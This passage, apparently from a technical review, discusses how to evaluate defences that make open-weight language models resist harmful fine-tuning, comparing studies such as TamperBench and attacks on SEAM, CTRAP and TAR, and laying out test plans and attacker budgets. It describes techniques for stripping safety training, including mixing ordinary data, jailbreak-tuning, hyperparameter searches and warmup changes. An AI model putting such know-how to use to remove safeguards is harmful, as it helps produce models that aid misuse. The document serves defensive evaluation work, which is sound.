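| Ordinary loss added, weight 0.20 | 9.4%, 44.6% | 65.7%, 52.9% |
| Mixed dataset, 20% harmful | 9.5%, 50.8% | 76.6%, 51.5% |

SEAM kept harmfulness far below the undefended model's in both attacks. But the attack with the mixed dataset caused almost no loss of ability, so the intended self-destruction didn't happen. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises its loss on harmful answers, which may explain why harmfulness stayed low.

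Neither experiment shows how much ordinary training SEAM can withstand. Harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% as the weight went from 0 to 0.20, the highest value tested. Both attacks ended just under the 10% threshold, and the paper's repeated runs of the harmful-only attack varied by about one point at the lower learning rates. In the worked example, a weight of 0.20 would have been too low to protect ability. Higher weights might have pushed the model over the 10% threshold, or diluted the harmful training so much that it failed. Wang and colleagues leave further attacks that preserve capability to future work.

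The absolute level of harm is also uncertain. The classifier gave the released SEAM model a score of up to 5.0% in one comparison even though GPT-4o found none of its answers harmful, so a score of 9.4% may correspond to very few harmful answers. (The two experiments also share three harmfulness scores, 5.5%, 5.5% and 9.1%, in the same positions. This may be a coincidence, but anyone reproducing them should check for a copying error.)

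SEAM's results on newer models depend on how much ability a model must keep for an attack to count as successful. After harmful-only attacks, Llama 3 models with about three billion and eight billion weights had harmfulness scores of 17.5% and 12.6% and ability scores of 40.4% and 35.5%. Both meet Wang and colleagues' criterion for a compromised model. But their ability scores had been 51.0% and 55.2% before the attacks, so neither would count as compromised if the limit were a 10% relative loss of ability.

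**CTRAP.** An attacker who includes general conversation in the training data would work directly against CTRAP, which relies on the attacked model failing at general conversation. Yi and colleagues used three ordinary fine-tuning tasks: labelling sentiment, sorting news into four categories and solving school maths problems. The first two would be poor choices for an attacker who wants to preserve the model's capabilities, because their answers are only a word or so long and a model could do well on them after losing the ability to write a useful paragraph.

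Zloczower and colleagues attacked CTRAP and SDD using only harmful examples. In cases where harmfulness rose only as ability fell, a combined loss might have preserved the model's ability.

Evaluators of these defences should therefore run both the harmful-only attack and the combined one, using several values of μ, including some above 1, and run the same attacks on the undefended reference. The ordinary data should be broad and come from neither the defence's training set nor the capability benchmark. If it overlaps with the benchmark, the attack may raise the score without preserving general ability. Evaluators should also report the number of harmful examples separately from the total, because a dataset that is 20% harmful needs five times as much training to cover the same harmful examples.

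TAR needs this test too, because failed attacks also tend to leave it with low general ability.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker can't tell from the published weights which defence the developer used, but may learn it from a paper or model card. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about SEAM. This attacker trains the model on harmful answers and adds SEAM's gradient term with the sign reversed, to undo the opposition between the gradients. Harmfulness stayed at or below 8.2% at all five learning rates, and at the three highest the model's ability collapsed to about 25%. They suggest that the shape of the loss surface makes the defence hard to undo. This is useful evidence, but they reported only one weight for the reversed term, 0.01, the same size as the defender's, and an attacker could try others.

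They also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, about 500 times as many examples as the original attack had used. Whether the data was ordinary, harmful or mixed, the model's ability never rose above 25.8%, about half the original model's 51.6%. So a complete collapse is hard to reverse, but an attacker has little reason to try, because the released weights are still available and starting again from them with gentler settings takes much less effort.

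Zloczower and colleagues used one objective throughout instead of designing attacks around particular defences, so that nobody could attribute a failure to a specially designed attack. This makes the failures they found more convincing, but a defence that survives their test could still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Preference and reinforcement learning

Nearly all of these attacks use supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of harmful answers supplied by the attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues name this focus as a limitation of their own work. (One of their test datasets is called Toxic-DPO, but the attack on it is supervised and doesn't use DPO.)

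An attack based on preference training would also directly lower the probability of a rejected answer, such as a refusal. With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training program raises the probability of those with high scores. Each method produces different gradients even on the same prompts, so each can change the weights differently.

Neither reinforcement learning nor preference training is necessarily a stronger attack than supervised training. Reinforcement learning makes little progress if the model almost never writes a harmful answer, because there is then almost nothing harmful to reinforce. A preference attack on SDD would match Chen and colleagues' formula more closely than the supervised attacks they ran, and might damage the model more. Wang and colleagues mention Token Buncher, a defence designed to make a model self-destruct under harmful reinforcement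 learning. Evaluators should state which objectives a test covered, because a result for supervised fine-tuning shouldn't be treated as a result for the other two.

Some attackers can misuse a model without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle against these attackers, so a fine-tuning test cannot support a claim about misuse as a whole.

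## Choosing a set of test attacks that predicts stronger ones

Evaluators can't try every attack, so they usually run a few and assume the results carry over to stronger ones. They can check this assumption by running a weaker and a stronger attack on the same defended models.

Let H_i^w and H_i^s be the harmfulness of model i after the weak and the strong attack, for n models, and let τ be the harmfulness at which a model fails. Then

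$$\text{level gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(H_i^{s}-H_i^{w}\big), \qquad \text{false-pass rate} = \frac{\#\{i : H_i^{w}<\tau \le H_i^{s}\}}{\#\{i : H_i^{w}<\tau\}}$$

The level gap is how much more harm the strong attack produces than the weak one, on average. The false-pass rate is the share of models that fail the strong test among those that passed the weak one. To compare rankings, the evaluator can use a rank correlation, which is 1 when both attacks put the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated.

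### A separate search for every model and attack

The broadest comparison of attacks is TamperBench, which covers 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defence. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each model:

- two that fine-tune on harmless text, one with full-parameter training and one with LoRA, to represent accidental damage
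- two that fine-tune on harmful examples in the same two ways
- one that fine-tunes on harmful examples translated into French
- three forms of *jailbreak-tuning*, which adds a jailbreak-style framing to the harmful examples so that the model learns to respond to it
- an embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and optimises the vectors the model receives as input.

For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, they tried 40 configurations per model. Optuna, a program that chooses new settings based on earlier results, varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA attacks, the adapter size. This came to 6,720 fine-tuning runs. The embedding attack used one published configuration because each run took seven or eight times as much compute.

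(The attacks drew on 1,350 examples at 16 per step, so a 1,024-step run has to repeat the data about twelve times. But the settings also specify a single pass, which would end every run after about 85 steps. Training software often lets the step limit override this, but anyone relying on the longer runs should check.)

For each of the 21 models, the search found an attack that raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while lowering the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. Competing objectives, a form of jailbreak-tuning, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the models, and its StrongREJECT score averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with full-parameter training and 0.81 with LoRA. On average, a well-tuned ordinary attack therefore came within 0.03 of the strongest attack in the suite, though the gap may be larger for individual models.

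Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and searched for attacks on each of the 21 resulting models. The averages in this table cover the malicious attacks.

| Defence | Result after the search |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
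| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average harmfulness of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores the defences had cut from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |
| TAR | Average harmfulness of 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 0.85 undefended; no effect on the other two models |

MMLU-Pro questions have ten choices, so a score of 0.07 to 0.09 is no better than guessing. The version of TAR that its developers released did somewhat better. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

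Some of these defences had looked effective against a single fixed attack. To check that their implementations worked, Hossain and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with LoRA and found that Booster cut the model's harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03. In a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CTRL cut it from 0.58 to 0.37. The main comparison used different models, so these results don't show exactly how much the search added. But an attack that only raises the undefended model to 0.18 leaves very little harm for a defence to prevent, and Booster's good result against it poorly predicted how it would do against the searched attacks.

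The measured level of harm also depends on the grader. Replacing a GPT-4o-mini grader with a smaller model trained to imitate it lowered the average for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.76, though the main differences between models mostly stayed the same. An evaluator comparing levels across studies therefore has to match the grader as well as the attack.

### Tuning a defence against a weak attack

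Another TamperBench experiment comes closest to the question of whether a weak proxy attack predicts a strong one. Several of the defences were meant for weaker attackers than the ones in the main comparison, so Hossain and colleagues created a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They then worked in three stages:

1. They searched 40 configurations of the weak attack on the undefended model and kept the most harmful one.
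2. They tried 30 configurations of the defence against that one attack and kept the configuration that left the model least harmful.
3. They searched again for the best weak attack and the best full-strength attack on the resulting model.

The experiment covered Booster and TAR-V (a version of TAR from another research group's code) on the same three models as before. The table gives the reported improvements under the weak attack, which apparently compare each defence's default settings with its tuned ones.

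| Defence and model | Weak attack: default settings | Weak attack: tuned settings | Full-strength attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

The weak attack did not predict the level of harm under the strong attack, and passing the weak test did not mean passing the strong one. For the three models with tuned settings, the weak attack understated the harm by at least 0.75, 0.41 and 0.60. If a model fails at 0.30, two of the three would pass the weak test but fail the strong one. The experiment provides little evidence about ranking, because every defended model, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

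Two benefits of the tuning did last. The low scores held up against new settings found by searching within the weak budget, so the tuned defences resisted more than one configuration. The tuned defences also did less damage to general ability in five of the six cases, which helps ordinary users but is unrelated to resisting an attack. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08 instead of 0.14.

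The 1,024-step attack trains on about 800 times as many harmful examples as the 64-step attack. At 16 examples per step, the shorter attack covers 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful, while the longer one covers 16,384, all harmful. Because the length and the proportion of harmful data both changed, the experiment can't show which change defeated the defences, or how much of the resistance would have survived a smaller increase.

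The experiment also provides little evidence about long simulations, because TAR-V and Booster each simulate only one step, while the original TAR simulates 64. None of the work discussed here reports the same experiment on a defence tuned with a 64-step simulation.

### Reducing an attack to one score

If an evaluator measures a model throughout an attack, the result is a pair of curves, one for harm and one for ability, which are awkward to rank. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine them into a single score. At each step t, they multiply safety (one minus WMDP biosecurity accuracy) by capability (average accuracy on MMLU and two other benchmarks). The *tamper resistance integral* is the area under the resulting curve:

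$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

The reported scores lie between 0 and 1, so they must also have been divided by the length of the attack, T, which makes each score an average over the run.

An average can hide the point at which a defence fails. The table shows the safety of two models in an invented example where both keep a capability of 0.60 throughout.

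| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average of safety × capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The averages are equal if straight lines join the measurements. But Model B's safety of 0.30 means it answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly, about as many as an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An attacker who reaches step 300 has recovered all the hazardous knowledge, whereas Model A never answers more than 50% of the questions correctly.

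The ranking also depends on how long the evaluator runs the attack. After 200 steps, Model B leads by 0.42 to 0.30. If both curves stay flat from step 500 to step 1,000, Model B's average falls to 0.24 and Model A leads. An evaluator therefore can't use scores from a 500-step attack to predict the ranking after a longer one without also knowing the shape of the curves.

Multiplying the safety and capability scores can also give a failed attack and a successful one almost the same result. If an attack fails because it reduces the model to guessing on four-choice questions, safety is 0.75 and capability is 0.25, for a product of about 0.19. If an attack restores all the hazardous knowledge and leaves the model fully capable, safety is 0.30 and capability is 0.60, for a product of 0.18. The integral is therefore a poor way to compare defences like SEAM and CTRAP, which are supposed to make the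 model collapse.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four full-parameter attacks of 500 steps on 11 models, measuring every 100 steps. Phi-3-Mini, an undefended model, ranked first with a score of 0.358, and TAR ranked last with 0.145 (the text gives 0.161, which would also be last). TAR's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Hossain and colleagues noticed the same kind of problem in a released TAR model, which gave no letter in 22% of its answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from formatting errors.

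The reported ranking stayed much the same across the four attacks, with the same models near the top each time. This is useful evidence that rankings can carry over between data sources. It doesn't show that rankings carry over to stronger attacks, because all four attacks used the same number of steps, learning rate and optimiser.

Small differences in the ranking are also unreliable. Llama 3 with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, just ahead of undefended Llama 3.1 at 0.316. Reducing the batch size from eight to four changed Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. The two models also have different starting points, and each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the comparison can't establish that the defence helped.

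### Predicting prompt attacks from changes to the model

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how well some attacks predict others. It examines whether attacks that change a model's weights or activations could help an evaluator anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A fine-tuning test needs a different prediction, from a short fine-tuning attack to a longer or better-tuned one.

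They made 64 models by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight checkpoints from each, then added a released TAR model to make 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured how much each attack raised accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The tampering attacks were pruning (removing the least important weights), disturbing the embeddings or an inner layer, fine-tuning on harmless text, and fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA or full-parameter training.

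The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. To make the test harder, the UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt attack that most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this private attack on 60 of the 65 models. An evaluator could therefore use the results of fine-tuning attacks as a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might achieve.

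That estimate works because fine-tuning was usually the stronger attack. A short fine-tuning attack is weaker than the long one it is used to predict, so the same reasoning does not apply.

The attacks that best tracked the differences between models were different from those that gave this cautious estimate. Disturbing the embeddings or the inner layer, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated with the success of the prompt attacks. Only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text also correlated clearly with the success of the private attack. An evaluator may therefore need different test attacks for ranking models than for getting an upper estimate.

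Che and colleagues also tested prediction on unfamiliar defences. They fitted a linear model that predicted the success of the worst prompt attack from the results of a few other attacks. They left out every model made with one unlearning method during fitting, then predicted the scores of those models. With four attacks as predictors, the fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83 when the predictors could include tampering attacks. Allowing tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

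The prompt attacks had similar results across the models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, but the results of the harmful fine-tuning attacks differed a great deal from one another. LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled attacks on the inner layers. This suggests that one fine-tuning attack is a poor predictor of another, even when both are short.

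The 65 models are not independent, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. Most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs, and all come from one original model, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. When Che and colleagues replaced WMDP with a different test of biology knowledge, the tampering results were mostly poor predictors, so a prediction that holds across attacks may not hold across tasks.

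Short attacks exposed most of these defences. A single step on 64 examples raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. (The paper describes all its fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps, but its settings include runs of 50.) TAR was the exception, with accuracy rising only from 28% to 36% under the best tampering attack, but it had so much trouble writing fluently that Che and colleagues considered its resistance unremarkable. A short attack can save an evaluator a lot of work by finding the weak defences early, but it is difficult to predict how the models that survive it will fare against stronger attacks.

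### Five ways to choose the attacks

An evaluator can use a fixed list of attacks, draw settings at random, search for good settings on the undefended model, search on the defended model, or hold out whole families of attacks. The table compares the number of runs each option needs for a suite of eight fine-tuning attacks, assuming a search tries 40 configurations of each attack. It excludes the runs that attack the undefended model for comparison.

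| Method | Attack runs for each defended model | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | 8 | Understates harm, especially once defenders know the suite |
| Random draw of 20 settings per attack | 160 | Understates the worst case |
| Search on the undefended model | 8, after 320 runs that all defences can share | Understates harm if the defence changes which settings work |
| Search on the defended model | 320 | May overstate harm by choosing lucky runs, or understate it if the search is too narrow |
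| Leaving out whole families | Depends on how the evaluator chooses the settings; may also require retraining the defence | Misleading if the families are too similar |

A fixed suite of attacks takes little compute to run, and everyone can repeat it exactly, so it is useful for comparing defences. But its settings may suit some models much better than others. Defenders can also tune against it, as Tamirisa and colleagues did with some of the 26 attacks they used on TAR. A suite may therefore predict well when it is new and less well as defenders adopt it.

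**Random draw.** Suppose a fraction q of the possible settings would break the defence. The chance of finding at least one of them in n independent random draws is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If 5% of settings work, ten random draws have a 40% chance of finding one, 20 draws have a 64% chance and 40 draws have an 87% chance. Random draws also provide an estimate of q, the share of settings that work. An attacker who picks settings at random needs 1/q attempts on average, so the estimate is useful when the attack budget includes tuning effort. The estimate depends on the range the evaluator draws from, because a wide range full of useless learning rates makes any defence look harder to break.

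*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives some evidence on random draws, though for an attack that involves no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav compared a full search over 96 attack settings with searches over fewer settings, counting a prompt as broken if any setting tried got a harmful answer. The paper reports that twenty random settings achieved about 60% of the full search's success rate on average, although the figures in its table work out nearer two thirds. Ten settings chosen for their success on a separate set of prompts achieved about 85%.

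The averages don't show how widely the benefit of choosing settings varies between defences. On BeaverTails prompts, the full search broke SEAM 73% of the time, ten random settings 26% and ten chosen ones 70%. Against TAR, the full search reached 26%, and ten settings reached 15% whether they were random or chosen. A low-compute method of choosing settings can therefore work very well on one defence and add nothing on another, which would distort a ranking of the two. A single chosen setting can also fail badly. On HarmBench, the setting that did best on the separate prompts broke SEAM only 8% of the time, while the best five broke it 90% of the time.

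**Search on the undefended model.** One search can be reused for any number of defences, but it can miss the settings that break a defended model, because those settings may not work at all on the undefended one, as in the toy attack earlier. This makes the defence look stronger than it is, and an evaluator can't tell by how much without searching on the defended model too. Hossain and colleagues used a search on the undefended model to choose the attack for tuning their defences, but they searched again before reporting the final scores.

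Searching for attack settings on the defended model is the most realistic method, because a real attacker would also adjust the attack to that model. It can still overstate the harm, because the highest of 40 noisy scores is usually partly luck. The evaluator should therefore rerun the winning settings with a new seed and new prompts.

The capability floor is also noisy. Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, so a score of 0.45 has a standard error of about two points. Under their 10% limit, a model with that score can lose 4.5 points. The released TAR model scores 0.18, so it can lose only 1.8 points, and its standard error is about 1.6. Over 40 trials, some damaged models will probably meet the limit by chance and some usable ones will fail it.

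A search can also miss the best attack. TamperBench's search maximised harmfulness and applied the capability limit only afterwards, so it may have spent many trials on settings that ruined the model. It could also only find attacks within the range it explored. In a separate experiment with 70 trials per version, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best LoRA scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Adding two other optimisers to the search made no difference, but this result doesn't justify leaving them out of a test, because that model had no added defence and Rosati and colleagues found that less common optimisers easily undid several defences.

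**Leaving out whole families** of attacks measures how well the selected attacks predict the results of new ones, whereas the other four methods select the attacks. The evaluator divides the attacks into families, uses some families to tune the defence or choose the test, and runs the rest only at the end. If the defender cooperates, the evaluator can repeat this with a different family left out each time, but each repeat requires training the defence again.

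The attack families have to be substantially different. In some of their predictions, Che and colleagues left out one prompt attack at a time, but the two most effective ones, GCG and AutoPrompt, both use gradients to search for prompts and had a correlation of 0.88. This makes it fairly easy to predict one from the other, and Che and colleagues point out that real unforeseen attacks may be much less similar to known ones.

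Kuo and colleagues show how badly a prediction can fail when the attack families differ. They tested SEAM and TAR with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The strongest single kind of attack raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR, compared with a rise from 13% to 85% for the undefended model. An evaluator who had tested only fine-tuning attacks could not have known that TAR would keep much of its advantage over the undefended model while SEAM would keep little.

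### Evidence from real attackers

The best check on a set of test attacks would compare its results with the modified models that people have made and shared after a release. None of the studies cited here makes this comparison. Most models also lack a prediction to check, since gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues know of any reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

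Che and colleagues came closest to testing whether simulated attacks predict a real one made after release. In a smaller experiment on refusals, one of their nine models was a publicly shared version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that someone had fine-tuned to comply with every request. They attacked it like the others, and it was the only one on which a prompt attack did better than fine-tuning. They did not test whether their attacks on the original Llama model would have predicted how harmful the shared version was.

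If a model has enough publicly shared modified versions, an evaluator could use them to check a set of test attacks. They would run the attacks on the original release, measure the modified versions on the same benchmarks, and look for any that are more harmful than the worst test result without being less capable. Finding one would show that the test attacks had underestimated how harmful the model could become.

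Finding none would be weaker evidence. People who modify a model to misuse it have good reasons not to publish the result. Those who do publish may stop at the first method that works, which can be very simple if the original model has no special defence against fine-tuning. Their models would then show how little effort was needed to remove an ordinary safeguard, but not what a determined attacker could do to a defended model.

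## Planning the test and wording the claim

Evaluators cannot yet check test attacks against what real attackers later do, so a test plan has to make an undeserved pass unlikely. Evaluators also have to write the plan before running any attacks, because choosing the budget or the capability floor after seeing the scores can turn a fail into a pass.

The findings so far suggest this order:

1. Fix the attack budget, the level of harm that counts as a failure and the capability floor.
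2. Record the simulated attacker, and note how each planned test attack differs from it.
3. Set aside at least one family of attacks that neither the defender nor the evaluator will use until the end.
4. Search for strong settings on the defended model.
5. Run the best settings for longer, up to the full budget, with several seeds each.
6. Run the same settings on the undefended reference.
7. Run the attacks from step 3.
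8. Report the worst successful run, with its settings and its cost.

The capability floor needs more than one benchmark. Hossain and colleagues used only MMLU-Pro. They justify this by reporting that attacked models that lost at least 10% of their MMLU-Pro score also lost at least 10% on tests of instruction following, conversation, maths and coding in 79–89% of cases, depending on the test. But this doesn't show that a model that keeps its MMLU-Pro score has kept its other abilities. Qi and colleagues found that TAR had lowered its biosecurity model's MMLU score from 65.7% to 55.0% before any attack. The model's score on school maths problems, which require a written solution, had fallen much further, from 74.4% to 4.8%.

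During the search, the evaluator should monitor the attacker's loss as well as the final scores. When Qi and colleagues attacked TAR, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large, and they suspected that the oversized updates were damaging the model. They lengthened the warmup from 30 steps to 100 and made the learning rate decay afterwards. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

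They also reran three attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They ran each attack with five seeds, and the best run of each scored above 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

Training on harmless text is a good attack family to hold out for testing, because it's unlike most simulated attacks. Qi and colleagues restored much of TAR's WMDP accuracy by training only on its retain set, which isn't supposed to contain the hazardous knowledge. Training on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour in a model defended with RepNoise. For a strict test, the harmless text should come from a new source, since TAR's simulated attacker also used the retain set.

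The scoring needs a check too. The first public version of TAR's biosecurity model scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and extracted the answers from its free-form replies, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. (The retrained version did not have this problem.)

The final report should lead with the worst run, because an average depends on how many versions of each attack the evaluator included. In the evaluation of TAR that Qi and colleagues examined, two of the 28 attacks used LoRA. Those two largely broke the defence but made up a fourteenth of the average.

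### An example plan

Suppose an evaluator is testing an eight-billion-weight model with a defence meant to keep it refusing harmful requests. The defence fails if an attacked model scores at least 0.30 on StrongREJECT while keeping at least 90% of the ability it had at release. The attack budget is 4,000 training steps of 64 examples each, plus the search.

The evaluator first searches 40 combinations of learning rate, warmup, schedule, optimiser, adapter size and share of ordinary text. The evaluator then runs the three best settings at four lengths with five seeds each, which makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 runs. The four lengths add up to 7,500 steps, and each setting runs at all four with every seed, so the 60 runs take 3 × 5 × 7,500 = 112,500 steps.

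| Stage | Runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the defended model, 500 steps per run | 40 | 20,000 |
| Best three settings at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, five seeds each | 60 | 112,500 |
| Same settings on the undefended reference at 50, 100, 250 and 500 steps, five seeds each | 60 | 13,500 |
| Attack family set aside, 1,000 steps per run | 20 | 20,000 |
| Total | 180 | 166,000 |

The reference model gets shorter runs because it should break much sooner. If it doesn't, the chosen settings may suit only the defended model, and the reference model will need its own search for settings.

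The search in this plan uses 500-step runs to choose settings for 4,000-step attacks, so it may favour settings that work quickly and then stall. This is similar to the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described. Replacing ten of the 40 search runs with 4,000-step runs would reduce the risk but add 35,000 steps.

The evaluator could instead run each of the 15 combinations of setting and seed once, for 4,000 steps, and save the model at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,000. This takes 60,000 steps instead of 112,500. But a learning-rate schedule meant for a long run makes a poor short attack, as with Zloczower and colleagues' early checkpoints. With a 400-step warmup, for example, the learning rate at step 500 is still close to its peak, whereas a separate 500-step attack would have finished its decay.

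A compromise is to start with the long runs, then add separate runs that stop before the step at which harm first appeared. If that was step 2,000, runs of 500 and 1,000 steps would add 22,500 steps, for a total of 82,500.

The evaluator can stop the test early only if the defence fails. When an attacked model crosses the harm threshold and clears the capability floor, the evaluator scores the same model again on new prompts to check that the first score wasn't luck. If the model still meets both conditions, the defence has failed at that budget, even if no other seed gives the same result. One lucky training run is enough because an attacker can keep the resulting model. The other seeds are still useful for estimating how many tries an attacker would need.

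A pass requires the evaluator to complete every planned run, including those for the family set aside, without a failure. The attacks must also have made the reference harmful. Any other result is inconclusive. The table gives three invented results, each showing the highest harmfulness among attacked models that cleared the floor. In all three, the reference reached 0.80 within 100 steps.

| Model | 500 steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Family set aside | Verdict |
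|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 | Pass |
| B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.66 | Not needed | Fail at 2,000 steps |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 | Inconclusive |

Model C never crosses the threshold, but with StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, a score of 0.27 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. Testing with more prompts could establish whether the model is below the threshold at 4,000 steps. But harm is still rising, so a slightly longer attack would probably succeed, and the evaluator should report that too.

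The result would also be inconclusive if the evaluator had trained only on harmful examples and every attacked model fell below the floor, because an attacker who added ordinary text might have kept the model working. Even Model A's pass is provisional, because an attack that works one time in five has about a one in three chance of failing on all five seeds.

### What to count as the budget

Steps are easy to control, but an attacker has to pay for data, computing time and skill. Each unit of budget leaves something out.

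| Unit | Good for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Comparing an attack with the defence's horizon | Batch size and length of examples |
| Examples | Judging how much data the attacker must collect | Length of examples, and repeats unless counted separately |
| Tokens | Comparing attacks with different batches and text lengths | Size of the model |
| Compute | Comparing attacks on different models | Skill, and failed runs unless the evaluator adds them |
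| Money | Comparing the attack with other ways to get a harmful model | Skill, and changes in price |
| Expertise | Judging which people could carry out the attack | Hard to measure, and shared code can replace it |

An evaluator can convert steps into compute with a common rule of thumb for training a model in full:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{steps} \times \text{examples per step} \times \text{tokens per example}$$

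At 256 tokens per example, a 4,000-step run in the plan above processes about 66 million tokens and needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a modern training chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes a little over two hours and costs between four and five dollars. The whole plan would cost around $180, not counting scoring or failed jobs. These rough figures are broadly in line with the estimate by Casper and colleagues that thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars.

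Some developers assume a much richer attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own attacks on gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget in US dollars for computing time. Even a million dollars would pay for more than 200,000 of the 4,000-step runs above, so a test limited to one such run covers only a tiny part of what that attacker could try.

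According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same assumed price, that would be about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Wallace and colleagues assume that their attacker lacks the expertise and compute to train such a model from scratch. If the attacker's budget is near the top of the range, the limit must be expertise, so a budget in dollars alone would describe the threat badly.

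Tuning effort can go into the same account. If the search costs C_search, each run costs C_run, and a fraction p of runs succeed, the attacker's expected cost is

$$C_{\text{search}} + \frac{C_{\text{run}}}{p}$$

Suppose two of the five seeds broke Model B at 2,000 steps. An attacker would then need 2.5 runs on average, or 5,000 steps, on top of 20,000 for the search. Somebody who copies the settings from a published paper can skip the search, and somebody who downloads another attacker's finished model can skip both the search and the runs. The evaluator should therefore report the steps for each separately.

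The few results on larger models don't suggest that size alone protects a model. In experiments they call preliminary, Hossain and colleagues ran 30-trial searches with LoRA and 64 harmful examples on two larger models without added defences. Harmfulness reached 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on their eight-billion-weight versions. None of these experiments tested a defence trained against a simulated attacker, so an evaluator can't assume that a defence that passes on a small model will also pass on a larger one.

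Attacks on a larger model don't always need proportionally more compute. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, so by the rule of thumb it needs less compute per token than an ordinary model with eight billion weights. The attacker still needs hardware with enough memory to hold all the weights.

### How developers test before release

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer choosing a worst-case attacker. Wallace and colleagues started by describing a person with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialist data, rather than by setting a number of training steps. They then simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods.

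The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. Then they tried to make it more skilled in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges at school and university level. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

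The attacked model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It also stayed below o3 in cybersecurity, where the extra training helped very little. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability, so this comparison contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

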